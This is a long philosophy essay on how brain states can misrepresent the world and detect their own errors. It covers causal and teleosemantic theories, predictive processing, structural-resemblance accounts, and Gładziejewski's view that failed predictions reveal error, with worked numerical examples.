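# Misrepresentation and Self-Detected Error in Generative-Model Theories of Content

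## What it takes for an inner state to be wrong

A theory of mental content tries to explain how a brain state, such as believing that it will rain, seeing an apple or remembering a street, can be about something outside the head. Because beliefs can be false and perceptions illusory, the theory also has to explain how a physical state can be wrong. One family of theories holds that the brain carries a predictive model of its surroundings, and that the model represents the world because its structure resembles the world's. Philosophers who hold such a view have to explain what it means for the model to be wrong. Some of them also think the system carrying the model should be able to detect when it is wrong.

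Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses "content" for the objects, properties and conditions that a representation refers to or is about. For example, while planning dinner he thinks that each person needs 150 grams of pasta, and because the thought has that content, it can be accurate or inaccurate. The vehicle is the physical state or structure that carries the content, such as a pattern of firing in a group of neurons. The target is what the system uses the representation to represent, and it sets the standard for accuracy. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, define vehicle and target in much the same way, allow that a target may not exist, and equate content with the conditions under which the representation would be correct. Misrepresentation is then representing a target as being some way that it is not.

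Suppose someone sees a cow in a field at night and takes it for a horse. The vehicle is some activity in the viewer's brain, the target is the animal in the field, and the content is that there is a horse there. The animal is a cow, so the viewer misrepresents it. This description assumes that the content is *horse*, which is hard to justify.

### The disjunction problem

The word "horse" is about horses because speakers use it to make one another think of horses. Thoughts can't get their meaning the same way, since that would explain thoughts by appeal to further thoughts. Many philosophers have therefore looked for a natural relation that could give thoughts their meaning, and causation is the obvious candidate. According to the simplest causal account, which Jerry Fodor named the crude causal theory, a type of mental symbol expresses whatever property reliably causes it to occur, as Cummins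 explains in *Covariance II*. On this theory, if horses reliably cause a certain brain state, that state means *horse*.

*Representation and Normativity*, a set of lecture notes, describes a case it attributes to Fodor, in which a man named Jones looks at a cow on a dark night and says "There is a horse." The cow has caused a brain state that only horses had caused before. If the state means whatever causes it, then it now means *horse or cow at night* rather than *horse*. The cow fits that description, so Jones has made no mistake. The same holds for any other apparent error, because whatever triggers the state becomes part of what the state means. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because each apparent error adds another "or" to the content.

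Replacing causation with information does not obviously help. Fred Dretske, who did most to develop the informational approach, used a relation he called indication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out his later version, in which a state of type R indicates a condition C only if C obtains and the probability of C, given R and suitable background conditions, is one. This definition rules out false indication. If cows at night sometimes trigger the state, the probability of a horse given the state is below one, so the state does not indicate a horse. Assuming nothing else triggers it, it indicates that there is either a horse or a cow at night. Smoke in a forest means fire in the same sense, since where there is smoke there has been fire. This kind of meaning leaves no room for falsehood, so it is not enough for beliefs, which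 can be false.

A defender of the causal theory could say that a state's content depends only on what triggers it in good conditions, such as daylight, a short distance and an unobstructed view. Cows do not trigger the horse state in those conditions, so they would not be part of its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes several difficulties with this move, two of which go back to Fodor. First, if only horses in good light count, the defender must explain why the state means *horse* and not *horse in good light*. Second, even if it means *horse* by day, the defender must explain why it keeps that meaning at night, when it has different causes. It is also unclear which link in the causal chain the state represents, since even at noon a horse affects the brain only through an image on the retina, and that image causes the state just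 as reliably. The entry reports no agreed way to pick out the right causes without appealing to meaning.

Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that error is possible if content requires only a positive correlation. A state can be more likely when a horse is present than when none is, and still sometimes occur without a horse. This is right, but the state also correlates positively with the disjunction, so something else must explain why its content is *horse* rather than the disjunction. They appeal to natural selection, and identify circumstances in which it would lead organisms to form a belief with the narrower content.

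The most popular repair also appeals to selection, but in a different way. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because pumping helped ancestral animals survive. A heart too damaged to pump still has that function. Teleosemantic theories extend this idea to representation. On Dretske's revised view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, whether evolution or learning gave it that function. If the viewer's brain state has the function of indicating horses, it fails to perform that function when a cow triggers it, so misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction.

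This explains error in natural terms without an outside interpreter, and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the explanation of error among the approach's advantages over its naturalistic rivals. He also notes a controversial consequence, which is that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts. Two physically identical brains could represent different things because they came about differently. It is also unclear whether the approach solves the disjunction problem. Altschul (2015) argues that for any description of a perceptual state that makes it false, another description will make it true and seem to satisfy the theory's condition on normal functioning just as well. For example, a state could be described as selected for detecting horses or for detecting large four-legged shapes of a certain outline, and on the second description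 the viewer at the window was right.

### Whether a state is wrong, and who can tell

Discussions of misrepresentation often conflate three questions that have separate answers. The first is whether a state can be wrong at all, which depends on whether it has a content that the world could fail to match. The second is who can judge that it is wrong. The third is whether the system that carries the state can detect the error itself and respond to it. A state can be wrong without anyone knowing, and an observer can know about an error that the system has not detected.

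*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a published dialogue that introduces the philosophical problem to researchers who study the insides of neural networks, illustrates the second question with an image classifier that labels a raccoon a cat. People call this a mistake because they already have a standard in mind, that the classifier should pick out real cats. A false sentence in an encyclopedia likewise depends on its readers and writers to misrepresent anything. Philosophers wanted a naturalistic theory to explain how a state could be wrong "by its own lights", with no interpreter to supply the standard. The function-based answer is meant to do this, but it does not guarantee that the organism can detect the error. A function that selection fixed long ago can make a state false without leaving any sign of the error inside the organism.

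Fodor recognized the difference between making an error and being able to detect it. In a passage that Bielecka and Miłkowski quote, he compares Macbeth, who is sometimes startled by the mere appearance of a dagger, with a frog that snaps at small pellets as readily as at flies. Both make mistakes, but Macbeth, like Fodor himself, is "in a position to recover", while the frog has no way to tell pellets from flies. Fodor did not take the idea much further. Mark Bickhard later did, and required any naturalistic theory of representation to account for the ability to detect error.

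Bielecka and Miłkowski describe a student, Alice, who waits at a bus stop with no posted schedule because she remembers that the direct bus to the university comes at 9:05. The service ended the day before. At 9:00 her belief that the bus will come is already false, but she can see no evidence of this. By 9:30 she has some evidence. The belief was just as false at 9:00, so its falsehood cannot consist in her noticing it. Bielecka and Miłkowski use the case for a different purpose, to argue that an observer needs to attribute a false belief to Alice to explain why a rational person is waiting there. But the case also suggests that detection might work through failed expectations, since Alice expected a bus that did not come.

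A reader's comment on the *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* dialogue proposes using a viewer's predictions to settle the cow case, where the viewer may have identified a horse or only a horse-or-cow-at-night. On this proposal, a viewer who expects a flashlight to reveal brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal confidence has the disjunctive concept and is not mistaken, while one who confidently expects a horse would be surprised. The predictions help to settle what the state means and also give it a way to be wrong. The error can go undetected, because the prediction about what the flashlight would reveal is wrong even if nobody ever switches it on. The proposal doesn't explain where the predictions get their own contents, but it shifts the question from what triggers a state to what the state leads the system to expect.

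### Predictive processing

Predictive processing is a theory of the brain that puts expectation at the centre of perception and action. Its core idea, as Wiese explains in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, is that the brain processes sensory signals from the bottom up and also predicts them from the top down, using estimates from a model with several levels.

The theory starts from the fact that sensory input is ambiguous. A dim shape in a field could be a horse, a cow or a parked trailer, and the same cow can produce very different inputs at different times of day. To act sensibly, the brain has to work out the likely cause. On this view, it does so with a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce observations. The causes are hidden only in the sense that the system has no access to them except through their effects on its senses.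 The model includes a prior probability for each hypothesis (how common horses are around here) and a likelihood (how probable this input would be if the shape were a horse). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis given the input is proportional to its prior times its likelihood.

Some made-up numbers illustrate this for the viewer at the window. Assume the animal can only be a horse or a cow, and the viewer's model gives horses a prior of 0.8 and cows 0.2, because the neighbour used to keep mostly horses. The dim shape is slightly more probable if the animal is a cow (0.6) than if it is a horse (0.5). Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.40 for the horse and 0.12 for the cow, so the probability of a horse is about 0.77. The animal is actually a cow, so the viewer is wrong despite reasoning well. A flashlight then shows black-and-white patches, which the model rates as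 improbable for a horse (0.05) and quite probable for a cow (0.6). If the two glimpses count as separate pieces of evidence, the probability of a horse falls to about 0.22.

The brain need not carry out this arithmetic explicitly. In the predictive version, the system uses its current hypothesis to predict the incoming signal, then compares the prediction with the signal that arrives. The difference is the prediction error. In a model with several levels, each level sends predictions to the level below, which sends back whatever the predictions fail to account for as error. A large error tends to make the system revise the hypothesis that generated the prediction.

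How much pressure depends on precision, the estimated reliability of a signal. A viewer should not abandon a well-supported belief because of one blurred glimpse, nor cling to a vague hunch in broad daylight. In the simplest case, where the system estimates a single quantity and all the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the rule is

new estimate = old estimate + [π_s / (π_s + π_p)] × prediction error,

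where π_s is the precision of the sensory signal and π_p the precision of the prior estimate. Suppose the viewer expects the animal to stand 160 centimetres at the shoulder and the input suggests 140, an error of minus 20. If the two sources are equally precise, the estimate moves halfway, to 150. If darkness makes the signal only a quarter as precise as the prior, the estimate moves a fifth of the way, to 156. Precision is itself something the system has to estimate, and it can get that wrong as well.

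A system can reduce prediction error in two ways. It can change its hypothesis to fit the input (perceptual inference), as the viewer does in switching from "horse" to "cow", or it can act to make the input fit its prediction (active inference). For example, a person reaching for a light switch in the dark expects to feel it under a finger, and moves the hand until the finger touches it. The two work together, because a system acts on its current hypothesis about the world, and each movement brings in new input that may or may not match its predictions.

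Over longer periods the model changes too. After a few evenings with a flashlight, the viewer's prior for cows in that field should rise, and the viewer may learn to trust outlines less after dark. According to Pain and Mann, the system updates its models using the difference between predicted and actual input, so its predictions become more accurate and prediction error falls over the long term. Error still rises and falls from moment to moment, even in a good model, because the world is noisy and keeps changing.

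To explain what the states of such a model are about, defenders usually appeal to a resemblance between the model's structure and the causal structure of the world. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, argue that a theory of this kind is closer to theories on which a state's content depends on its role within the whole system than to causal and teleosemantic theories. If so, the horse hypothesis does not mean *horse or cow at night* merely because a cow once triggered it.

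The remaining difficulty is that a system cannot detect its errors by comparing its model directly with the world, because no system has access to the world except through its senses. A prediction error is a difference between two signals the system already has, one generated by its model and one received through its senses, and neither is the cow itself. Going closer or fetching a flashlight produces more input, often much better input, but the system has to interpret it with the same model.

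A false hypothesis can predict the available input well. When someone mistakes a cow for a horse in a dark field, prediction error stays low as long as the field stays dark, because *horse* accounts for the dim shape about as well as *cow* does.

Some philosophers take this limit as a reason to distrust the whole picture. In *Of Bayes and Bullets*, Anderson argues that Hohwy's version, which secludes the mind behind its sensory input, leads to epistemic internalism or even idealism, and that Andy Clark's more action-oriented version does too. The limit alone does not seem to imply either view. The cow really does cause the light that reaches the viewer's eye, so the world constrains the input whether or not the system can inspect the world directly. The limit does imply that such a system can detect its own misrepresentation only indirectly, through something on its own side of the senses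 that tends to go wrong when the model does. The two main candidates in the literature are the failure of actions that the system bases on a false hypothesis and a gap between the system's working estimate and what its own generative model implies.

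## How a model that represents by resemblance can misrepresent

If an inner model represents the world by resembling it, its errors must have something to do with failures of resemblance. The usual example is a map, which guides a visitor because its layout matches the town's. A generative model is supposed to guide an animal in the same way. Many philosophers now accept something like this view. Artiga (2026) lists ten works that defend some version of the claim that a mechanism represents partly by exploiting a correspondence with the world, and quotes Gualtiero Piccinini's remark that a consensus is emerging. Only some of these philosophers also hold that the correspondence determines what a representation is about, which is harder to defend.

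### Structural resemblance

The resemblance has to be more abstract than shared properties, since nothing in the brain turns red and round when someone looks at an apple. In *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, O'Brien and Opie (2004) define such a resemblance between two systems, a set of objects V with relations ℜV among them and a set of objects O with relations ℜO. The systems resemble each other if at least some objects in V can be paired one-to-one with objects in O, and at least some relations in ℜV one-to-one with relations in ℜO, so that whenever a paired relation holds among paired objects in V, its counterpart holds among their counterparts in O.

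A rail map might show four dots in a row, labelled P, Q, R and S from left to right, for a line whose trains stop at stations P, Q, R and S in that order. We can match each dot to the station of the same name, and match *to the left of* to *earlier on the line*. Dot P is to the left of dot Q and station P comes before station Q. The same holds for every other pair, so the map structurally resembles the line. The dots don't have to look like stations, because structural resemblance requires only that the pattern of relations be the same.

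In a generative model the objects are hypotheses and the relations are probabilistic dependencies. Kiefer and Hohwy's example in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models* is a "dog" hypothesis that makes barking sounds more probable and whose prior depends on the setting, such as town or country, daylight or dusk. The model resembles the world to the extent that real dogs, barks and settings depend on one another in the same way. The "dog" hypothesis is about dogs because of its place in a network that as a whole resembles part of the world, not because the hypothesis resembles a dog. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that nothing can fix the content of one part of the model without fixing the content of the other parts.

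### Why the system has to exploit the resemblance

Resemblance is too common to explain representation on its own, because any two things resemble each other in some respect. It is also symmetric, so a town resembles its map as much as the map resembles the town, but the town does not represent the map. The standard remedy for both problems is to require that a system exploit the resemblance, that is, rely on it to get things done.

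In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) turn this requirement into a causal claim, that the degree of similarity between vehicle and target affects the success of some capacity. They borrow a test from the philosopher James Woodward, on which one variable causes another if, under some background conditions, changing only the first would change the second. Their main example is the rat's hippocampus, where neurons called place cells tend to fire together in a pattern that matches the distances between places in the rat's surroundings. They imagine an experimenter who distorts this pattern in a rat that has already learned a maze. If the rat exploits the resemblance, it should get worse at finding food as the distortion increases.

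Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that changing the map changes what the rat does, but whether the new behaviour succeeds also depends on the maze. If the experimenter also rebuilt the maze to fit the altered map, the rat would find its food as easily as before. This seems right, and it means that success depends on how well the map and maze fit each other. It also answers the objection that the map is the only cause of the rat's success because the experimenter interferes only with the rat's brain.

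A thermostat contains a resemblance that it doesn't exploit. Its metal strip bends as the room warms, and the strip's curve at 33 °C is closer to its curve at 34 °C than to its curve at 17 °C, so the possible curves resemble the possible temperatures. But the thermostat would work just as well if someone altered the strip so that its curve at 33 °C came closer to its curve at 17 °C, provided each curve still switched the furnace correctly.

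Exploited resemblance may not be enough for representation. A key opens a lock because its ridges match the lock's pins, but nobody thinks that a key represents a lock. To separate structural representations from mere detectors, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also require that the system be able to activate the representation internally, with some independence from what is happening to its target at the time. For example, a rat's place cells can fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes while the rat is asleep or planning. This condition would also exclude keys, which do nothing until someone turns them.

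### An inaccurate map and a misplaced reader

A passenger with a rail map can end up at the wrong station if the map is inaccurate, perhaps because the printer swapped two stops. She can also end up there with an accurate map if she dozes off and wakes up thinking the train is at Q when it is at R. Kiefer and Hohwy describe the printer's mistake as a mismatch in structure and the passenger's as improper registration of the map with the line, and they note that Gładziejewski draws the same distinction. The passenger can't tell which mistake to correct just from arriving at the wrong station.

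The viewer who took a cow for a horse may have made either mistake, or both. If the viewer's model is right about how cows and horses look and how common they are, the viewer has only picked a false hypothesis, which can happen even when that hypothesis is very probable. If the neighbour sold the horses last spring but the model still gives horses a prior of 0.8, the model is also inaccurate, and this made the wrong choice more likely. Kiefer and Hohwy expect the two mistakes to go together on average, because a model that matches the structure of its environment will usually lead to true hypotheses.

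### What the map is a map of

Both mistakes presuppose that the map has a target, and resemblance cannot supply one. Suppose the map shows P, Q, R, S, but the trains actually run P, R, Q, S. The map is wrong about this line but right about any line whose four stations come in the order it shows. If a map represents whatever it resembles, this map represents those other lines instead, so it contains no error.

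A further problem is that the definition permits any one-to-one pairing. If dot Q is paired with station R and dot R with station Q, the map fits even the line it was supposed to misrepresent. Brain states lack the printed names that rule out this swap on a real map.

A richer map does better. Suppose it also correctly shows an interchange at Q and a ferry at R. Swapping the two dots would now repair the order but put the interchange and the ferry at the wrong stations, so the pairing that fits best overall keeps Q with Q and leaves one mistake in the order. Kiefer and Hohwy seem to mean something like this when they describe misrepresentation as a divergence in structure against a background of similarity large enough to give the model its content. The extra detail helps to settle which dot goes with which station, but only once something else has settled which line the map is for, because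 another line with the right order, an interchange at its second stop and a ferry at its third would still fit perfectly.

Wiese, in *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?*, discusses an example from Frances Egan that illustrates the same problem. A cash register that adds 1 and 1 goes through the same states whether the customer is buying an apple and a pear or two other things at the same price. Its structure matches the arithmetic but doesn't determine which goods the prices are for.

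**Use and function.** We would naturally say that the passenger's map is about the line she is riding, and accounts based on use and function generalise this answer. Rats store separate maps for separate mazes. Suppose a rat in maze B activates its map of maze A. The map still resembles A very well, but the rat is looking for food in B, and its success depends on how well the map fits B. B is therefore the target, and the rat misrepresents it. The error is like that of a person using an accurate map in the wrong place, except that nobody is reading the rat's map. For Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, success means contributing to a capacity of the larger mechanism, such as navigation. Shea likewise ties content to the correspondence that explains how a system carries out its functions, but he gives a larger role to the selection or learning that established those functions.

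Neither version requires assuming that the rat already has thoughts about its maze, which is an advantage. But both still face the old problem that more than one description of a function can fit the same facts.

In *Representations, targets, and attitudes*, Cummins (1996) separates a representation's content from its target. He starts from a theory of error and works out what content must be like for error to be possible. He concludes that content must be intrinsic to the representation, and so independent of how the system uses it and its causal role in the system. The target, however, depends on the purpose for which the system applies the representation.

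If every use of a state helped to fix its content, the disjunction problem would return, because each misuse would become part of what the state means. Intrinsic content avoids this because it does not depend on use. The rail map's content is a certain order of four things, and it stays the same when the map lies in a drawer or when somebody uses it on a different line. The same map can therefore be right about one line and wrong about another.

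*Representation and unexploited content* gives another reason to separate content from use. It argues that a representation can have content that the system cannot yet exploit, and that teleosemantic theories cannot allow for this. Suppose the dots on the rail map happen to be spaced to scale, but no passenger has noticed. If content is intrinsic, the spacing already represents the distances, whereas if content depends on what passengers do with the map, the spacing represents nothing until somebody starts to judge distances by it.

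The drawback of Cummins's solution is that intrinsic content seems to specify very little. An ordering of four things fits four stations, four weekdays or four people in a queue equally well. Something about the target has to make the map a map of a railway, and since a target depends on a purpose, Cummins needs an account of purposes as much as Shea does.

**Hypothetical worlds.** People can daydream about places that do not exist, reason about them and find routes through them. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude from this that a structural representation primarily stands in for a hypothetical world with a certain structure, which in perception and action can be more or less like the actual world. Taking the rat in its maze as the model case would instead limit structural representations to things their owner interacts with causally. Kiefer and Hohwy find their reading, which they call Kantian, less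 strained than insisting that everything a person imagines somehow represents that person's physical surroundings. They also note that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of generative models of perception, has described the contents of mental states as hypothetical worlds.

Taken alone, this brings back the original difficulty, because every model perfectly fits the hypothetical world that has exactly its structure. Kiefer and Hohwy concede in a footnote that a model compared only with that world could not misrepresent, and so arguably would not represent anything either. They therefore require an independent standard of comparison, which they say either the actual world or a fictional description could provide. For example, someone who imagines Sherlock Holmes living at 212B Baker Street is mistaken because the stories put him at 221B, even though Holmes is fictional.

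The footnote does not explain how a system comes to have one standard and not another. The paper comes closest to an answer when it suggests that a state's covariation with outside causes may help to mark it as perceptual. One could then say that only states controlled by the senses are judged against the actual surroundings, but that would wrongly exempt plans. Planning tomorrow's walk is no more controlled by the senses at that moment than daydreaming about an invented island, yet only the plan can be wrong about the actual world.

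An appeal to use handles the planner well. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski allow representations of future and merely possible situations, and they hold that planning works to the extent that the simulated route unfolds as the real one would. The appeal to use explains less about the daydreamer's island. If nothing the daydreamer does depends on whether the imagined island resembles anything, the daydream has no target that it could fail to fit. That may be the right verdict, because nobody would accuse the daydreamer of getting the island wrong. The account still has to explain why the daydream is about an island at all. One explanation could be that the daydreamer's model gets its contents from its everyday use in dealing with real coasts and beaches, and that daydreaming recombines them. Cummins's separation of content from target allows a shorter answer, that a daydream can have a content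 without having a target.

For perception and action, then, all three approaches can agree that the standard is the environment the animal is dealing with. The remaining disagreement is about content. Cummins makes content independent of a state's causal role in the system, while Kiefer and Hohwy say that the contents of a model's parts depend, in effect, on their internal roles. A child's model might predict, for example, that whales have gills. If that prediction is part of the role that gives the "whale" hypothesis its content, the child might be right about some imaginary animal with gills rather than wrong about whales. To count the child as wrong, Kiefer and Hohwy need the hypothesis to correspond to real whales despite the mistake, which it does only if the model's other predictions about whales are good enough.

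### How bad a model can be

It is hard to say how much resemblance is enough, partly because accuracy depends on which relations one counts. The rail map that shows P, Q, R, S for a line that runs P, R, Q, S gets the order right for five of the six pairs of stations, all except Q and R. But it gets all three next stops wrong, since the train goes from P to R, from R to Q and from Q to S. The map is reliable for a passenger who wants to know whether Q comes before S, but a passenger who boards at P and gets off at the first stop, expecting Q, will be at R. So a single number for how much the map resembles the line means little until somebody says what the map is for.

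Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect success to rise with a representation's similarity to its target only up to a point. A representation that copied every detail of its target would take too many resources to build and run. A statistical model that fits past data too closely also captures chance patterns in them, so it predicts new cases badly. Kiefer and Hohwy compare this fault to ink spilled on a map, which adds features that correspond to nothing on the ground.

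Kiefer and Hohwy doubt that there is a deep difference between ignorance, where a model leaves something out, and error. They imagine a simple model that has one "dog-or-sheep" hypothesis where it should have two. This hypothesis seems true of a sheep, since a sheep is either a dog or a sheep. But suppose, for illustration, that muzzles are about 10 centimetres long in dogs and 20 in sheep. A model with two hypotheses can predict two clusters of lengths. A model with only one would fit a single bell curve to both clusters, and would therefore predict that most muzzles are around 15 centimetres long, a length that hardly any of the animals have.

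They are right that this model makes an error, but the example does not show that every omission is an error. The single bell curve is wrong because it gives the model a false expectation about muzzles. A model with no variable for muzzle length would have no expectation about it, just as a rail map that leaves out the streets is not wrong about the streets. Useful simplifications can be of either kind, but only those that produce false expectations seem to count as misrepresentations.

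A model can fit its surroundings so badly that it is no longer clear whether it represents them at all. Whether any pattern is left to exploit matters more here than a low score. A map printed in reverse gets every pair of stations in the wrong order, but a passenger who noticed this could read it from right to left and never get lost. For Kiefer and Hohwy, a model acquires contents about the world only once its representations are largely true. This happens gradually, so early in learning the model represents the world only in an indefinite way. On this view, an untrained model is not yet about much, so it is not mistaken about nearly everything. It also follows that no model could be wrong about almost everything around it, since a model that bad would be about some other, hypothetical world.

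An account based on function puts the boundary elsewhere. If an experimenter completely scrambled a trained rat's place cells, the map would stop helping the rat, but guiding the rat would still be its function, so it makes sense to say that the rat now misrepresents its maze very badly. A patch of neurons that has never helped any animal find its way has no such function, so its failure to resemble the maze is not an error. Even if its activity happened to match the maze, it would not be a map.

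## Gładziejewski's account of error detected through failed predictions

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, proposes that a cognitive system can detect its own errors when actions that rely on its model fail. In much the same way, a visitor who turns where her map shows a street and meets a wall can find out that the map is wrong without seeing the town from the air. Gładziejewski applied the proposal to predictive processing a year later.

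Error detection is one of four features that Gładziejewski thinks make a map a representation and would make something in the brain one too. A map also structurally resembles its target, guides action through this resemblance, and can do so while detached from the target.

In the 2015 paper, Gładziejewski says that the four features are jointly sufficient, because anything with all four works enough like a map, but not individually necessary. A creature could then make mistakes it can't discover, like Fodor's frog, which can't tell pellets from flies. Later he writes that a genuinely representational mechanism "needs" the resources to detect its errors, which would exclude the frog. The looser reading seems better, because a creature can be wrong without being able to find out.

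### A car that checks its map

His main illustration is a self-driving car, which he takes from Robert Cummins and William Ramsey. The car has to get through an S-shaped track, and it contains an S-shaped groove. As the car moves forward, a rudder slides along the groove and turns the steering wheel, so the car gets through if the groove has the same shape as the track.

Suppose the groove has some other shape. Gładziejewski distinguishes the track the car is driving through from the track on which this groove would guide it successfully. He takes the second track to be the groove's content, so there is an error whenever the two tracks differ. The car can't detect this mismatch directly, but it can register a crash. Gładziejewski borrows from Mark Bickhard the idea that failed action can reveal a false representation.

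He describes two ways to build such a check into a more sophisticated car, which first sends a miniature of itself through a model track and picks the groove that does best. One car has touch sensors on its sides, and after a certain number of bumps a detector stops it and restarts the search for a better groove. The other car and its miniature both have distance sensors. The car compares its readings from the real drive with the miniature's readings from the simulated one, and stops if they differ too much.

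Comparing predictions with sensor readings can reveal an error before it causes a failure. On a wide track, a car with a slightly crooked groove might drift towards a wall and back without touching it. The touch sensors would register nothing, but the distance readings would differ from the simulated ones.

Facchin (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, points out that both designs need an extra monitoring part, either to read the feedback or to compute the difference. A car with only a groove and a rudder can have the wrong map, but nothing in it responds to the error. For Gładziejewski, the monitoring part can be just a reliable indicator, as long as it makes the mechanism react when the map is false. It does not have to represent the map as false, so he does not have to explain representation by appeal to further representations.

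### From a toy to a tiger

A brain that works as predictive processing describes already compares predictions with input all the time, so it has the monitoring part that the simple car lacks. Gładziejewski's 2016 argument adds a definition of the errors that this comparison is supposed to reveal. A system misrepresents when two conditions hold:

1. It has chosen a hypothesis whose place in the model does not correspond to the place of the actual cause in the causal structure of the world.
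2. As a result, it acts in ways that fail to keep prediction error low, on average and in the long run, for the type of circumstances it is in.

Gładziejewski's example is a person who mistakes a tiger for a plush toy. We can suppose that this person's model associates toys with softness and stillness, and tigers with growling and sudden movement. The person has matched the tiger to the wrong place in the model, and tries to hug it.

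The attempt involves predictions, such as that the thing will stay where it is. When the tiger moves, the input no longer matches the predictions, and an error signal passes up the system. Precision determines how much weight the signal gets. If the weighted error reaches a threshold, the system returns to perceptual inference to find a hypothesis that fits the input better. Once the system settles on "tiger", it also predicts that it will not remain next to a large predator, and the person makes that prediction true by running away.

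In the version of the theory Gładziejewski adopts, an organism expects to be in conditions where its kind can survive, so starvation, injury and a nearby tiger all produce large prediction errors. A large error indicates that the organism's actions are going badly. Since actions tend to go better when the hypotheses behind them are true, he concludes that the size of the error also indicates how wrong the system is about the world. He treats misrepresentation as a matter of degree, probably proportional to the prediction error a hypothesis produces in the circumstances.

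### Ten encounters with a tiger

The definition refers to the long run because a false hypothesis can do better than a true one for a while. Suppose someone steps towards a real tiger ten times. The tiger stays still seven times and moves 4 units the other three. The toy hypothesis predicts a movement of 0 every time, and the tiger hypothesis predicts the average movement, 1.2. A person who believed the tiger hypothesis would probably not step forward at all, so the example compares what the two hypotheses predict for the same steps.

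We can measure error by squaring the difference between the predicted and actual movement. When the tiger is still, the error is 0 for "toy" and 1.44 for "tiger". When it moves, the error is 16 for "toy" and 7.84 for "tiger". The averages over ten occasions are

toy: (7 × 0 + 3 × 16) / 10 = 4.8

tiger: (7 × 1.44 + 3 × 7.84) / 10 = 3.36.

The true hypothesis, "tiger", does better overall, although it does worse on seven occasions out of ten. If each step has a 30% chance of making the tiger move, the false hypothesis has a 70% chance of being ahead after one step. After five steps that chance falls to about 17%, because a single movement is enough to put "tiger" ahead. Gładziejewski, following Hohwy, makes the general point that an inaccurate hypothesis sometimes keeps error low but becomes less likely to do so with more samples.

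Whether the system responds to an error also depends on the precision it assigns to the signal. Suppose it multiplies the average error by this precision and looks for a new hypothesis if the result is above 1. In poor light it might set the precision at 0.1. The weighted error is then 0.48 for "toy" and 0.336 for "tiger". Both are below 1, so a person who started with "toy" keeps that hypothesis and never notices the mistake.

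A higher precision does not simply solve the problem, as these figures show.

| Precision | Weighted error for "toy" | Weighted error for "tiger" | Hypotheses above the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.336 | neither |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.84 | "toy" |
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.36 | both |

At a precision of 1, the system would also abandon the true hypothesis, because even someone who knows the animal is a tiger can't predict exactly when it will move. With these numbers, the threshold separates the two hypotheses only if the precision is between about 0.21 and 0.30. So the system needs a reasonable estimate of how unpredictable tigers are before it can use the size of an error to judge whether it has made a mistake.

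The result also depends on whether the system averages errors across occasions. If it applied the threshold to each occasion separately, even at a precision of 0.1 a single movement would give "toy" a weighted error of 1.6 and trigger a revision, while giving "tiger" an error of only 0.784. Gładziejewski's account requires a threshold but doesn't specify how long the error has to build up. A system that reacts to single occasions would catch this mistake sooner, but it would also react more often to noise.

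Instead of using a threshold, a system could compare how well each hypothesis would have predicted the same input. It would then prefer "tiger" because 3.36 is less than 4.8, unless its prior strongly favoured toys. This is closer to Gładziejewski's definition, which counts a false hypothesis's average error as large when it is larger than an accurate hypothesis would have produced. But a system can make this comparison only if it has the accurate hypothesis available. If its model doesn't include tigers, it may still misrepresent one, but it can't find out by trying "tiger" and seeing the error fall.

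### A wrong guess or a wrong model

A system that has registered an error still has to work out what to change. Like the passenger who ends up at the wrong station, it may have an inaccurate map, or it may be mistaken about where it is on an accurate one. In Gładziejewski's example, a person's model is inaccurate if it doesn't distinguish real tigers from toy ones. If the model does distinguish them, but the person mistakes a tiger for a toy because the sensory signal is noisy, the person has misapplied an accurate model.

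On his account, the system treats an error as a misapplication of the model if it replaces its current hypothesis and leaves the model alone, and as a fault in the model if it changes the model itself. It might change the model by adjusting the probabilities that connect tigers with movement, or by removing parameters it doesn't need, which some researchers think happens during dreaming.

A prediction can fail because a person has misidentified an object or because his model of that kind of object is wrong. In *Are generative models structural representations?*, Facchin (2021) describes a person who drinks what he takes to be coffee, doesn't get the expected taste, and revises his view of what is in the cup. In *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, Facchin describes a drinker who correctly identifies a glass of vodka but whose model predicts that vodka will taste like water. This drinker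 needs to change the model, not his view of what is in the glass.

Both drinkers start from the same kind of signal, an unexpected taste. The vodka drinker could conclude that vodka doesn't taste like water, or that the glass doesn't contain vodka, and the two conclusions might explain the taste equally well. If he decides the glass contains something else, he gives up a true hypothesis and keeps a false model.

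Gładziejewski accepts that failed action alone can't separate the two faults. He matches each fault to a response, so the system's response indicates which fault it has in effect assumed, but not whether that assumption is right. Further drinks could help tell the faults apart, since an error that recurred with every bottle of vodka would count against the model's expectations about vodka. But the system would need some record of its earlier errors to use that evidence.

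He also mentions a third possibility, which he credits to a reviewer. The system may represent the world correctly but miscalculate the difference between the predicted and actual signals. Its action can then fail even though neither the hypothesis nor the model is at fault. He therefore calls prediction error a fallible sign of misrepresentation.

### Errors that do no harm

Gładziejewski says that he partly explains representational error through practical error. He compares this with teleosemantics and with theories that explain truth through the success of actions. But he makes practical failure both part of the definition of misrepresentation and the means of detecting it. It seems to follow that a false hypothesis that never leads to practical failure is not a misrepresentation.

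Some harmless mistakes are no problem for Gładziejewski. Suppose someone walks past a sleeping tiger once, takes it for a toy, and comes to no harm. His definition concerns how well such a hypothesis does on average in that type of circumstance, and treating tigers as toys generally goes badly. The definition therefore correctly implies that the walker misrepresented the tiger.

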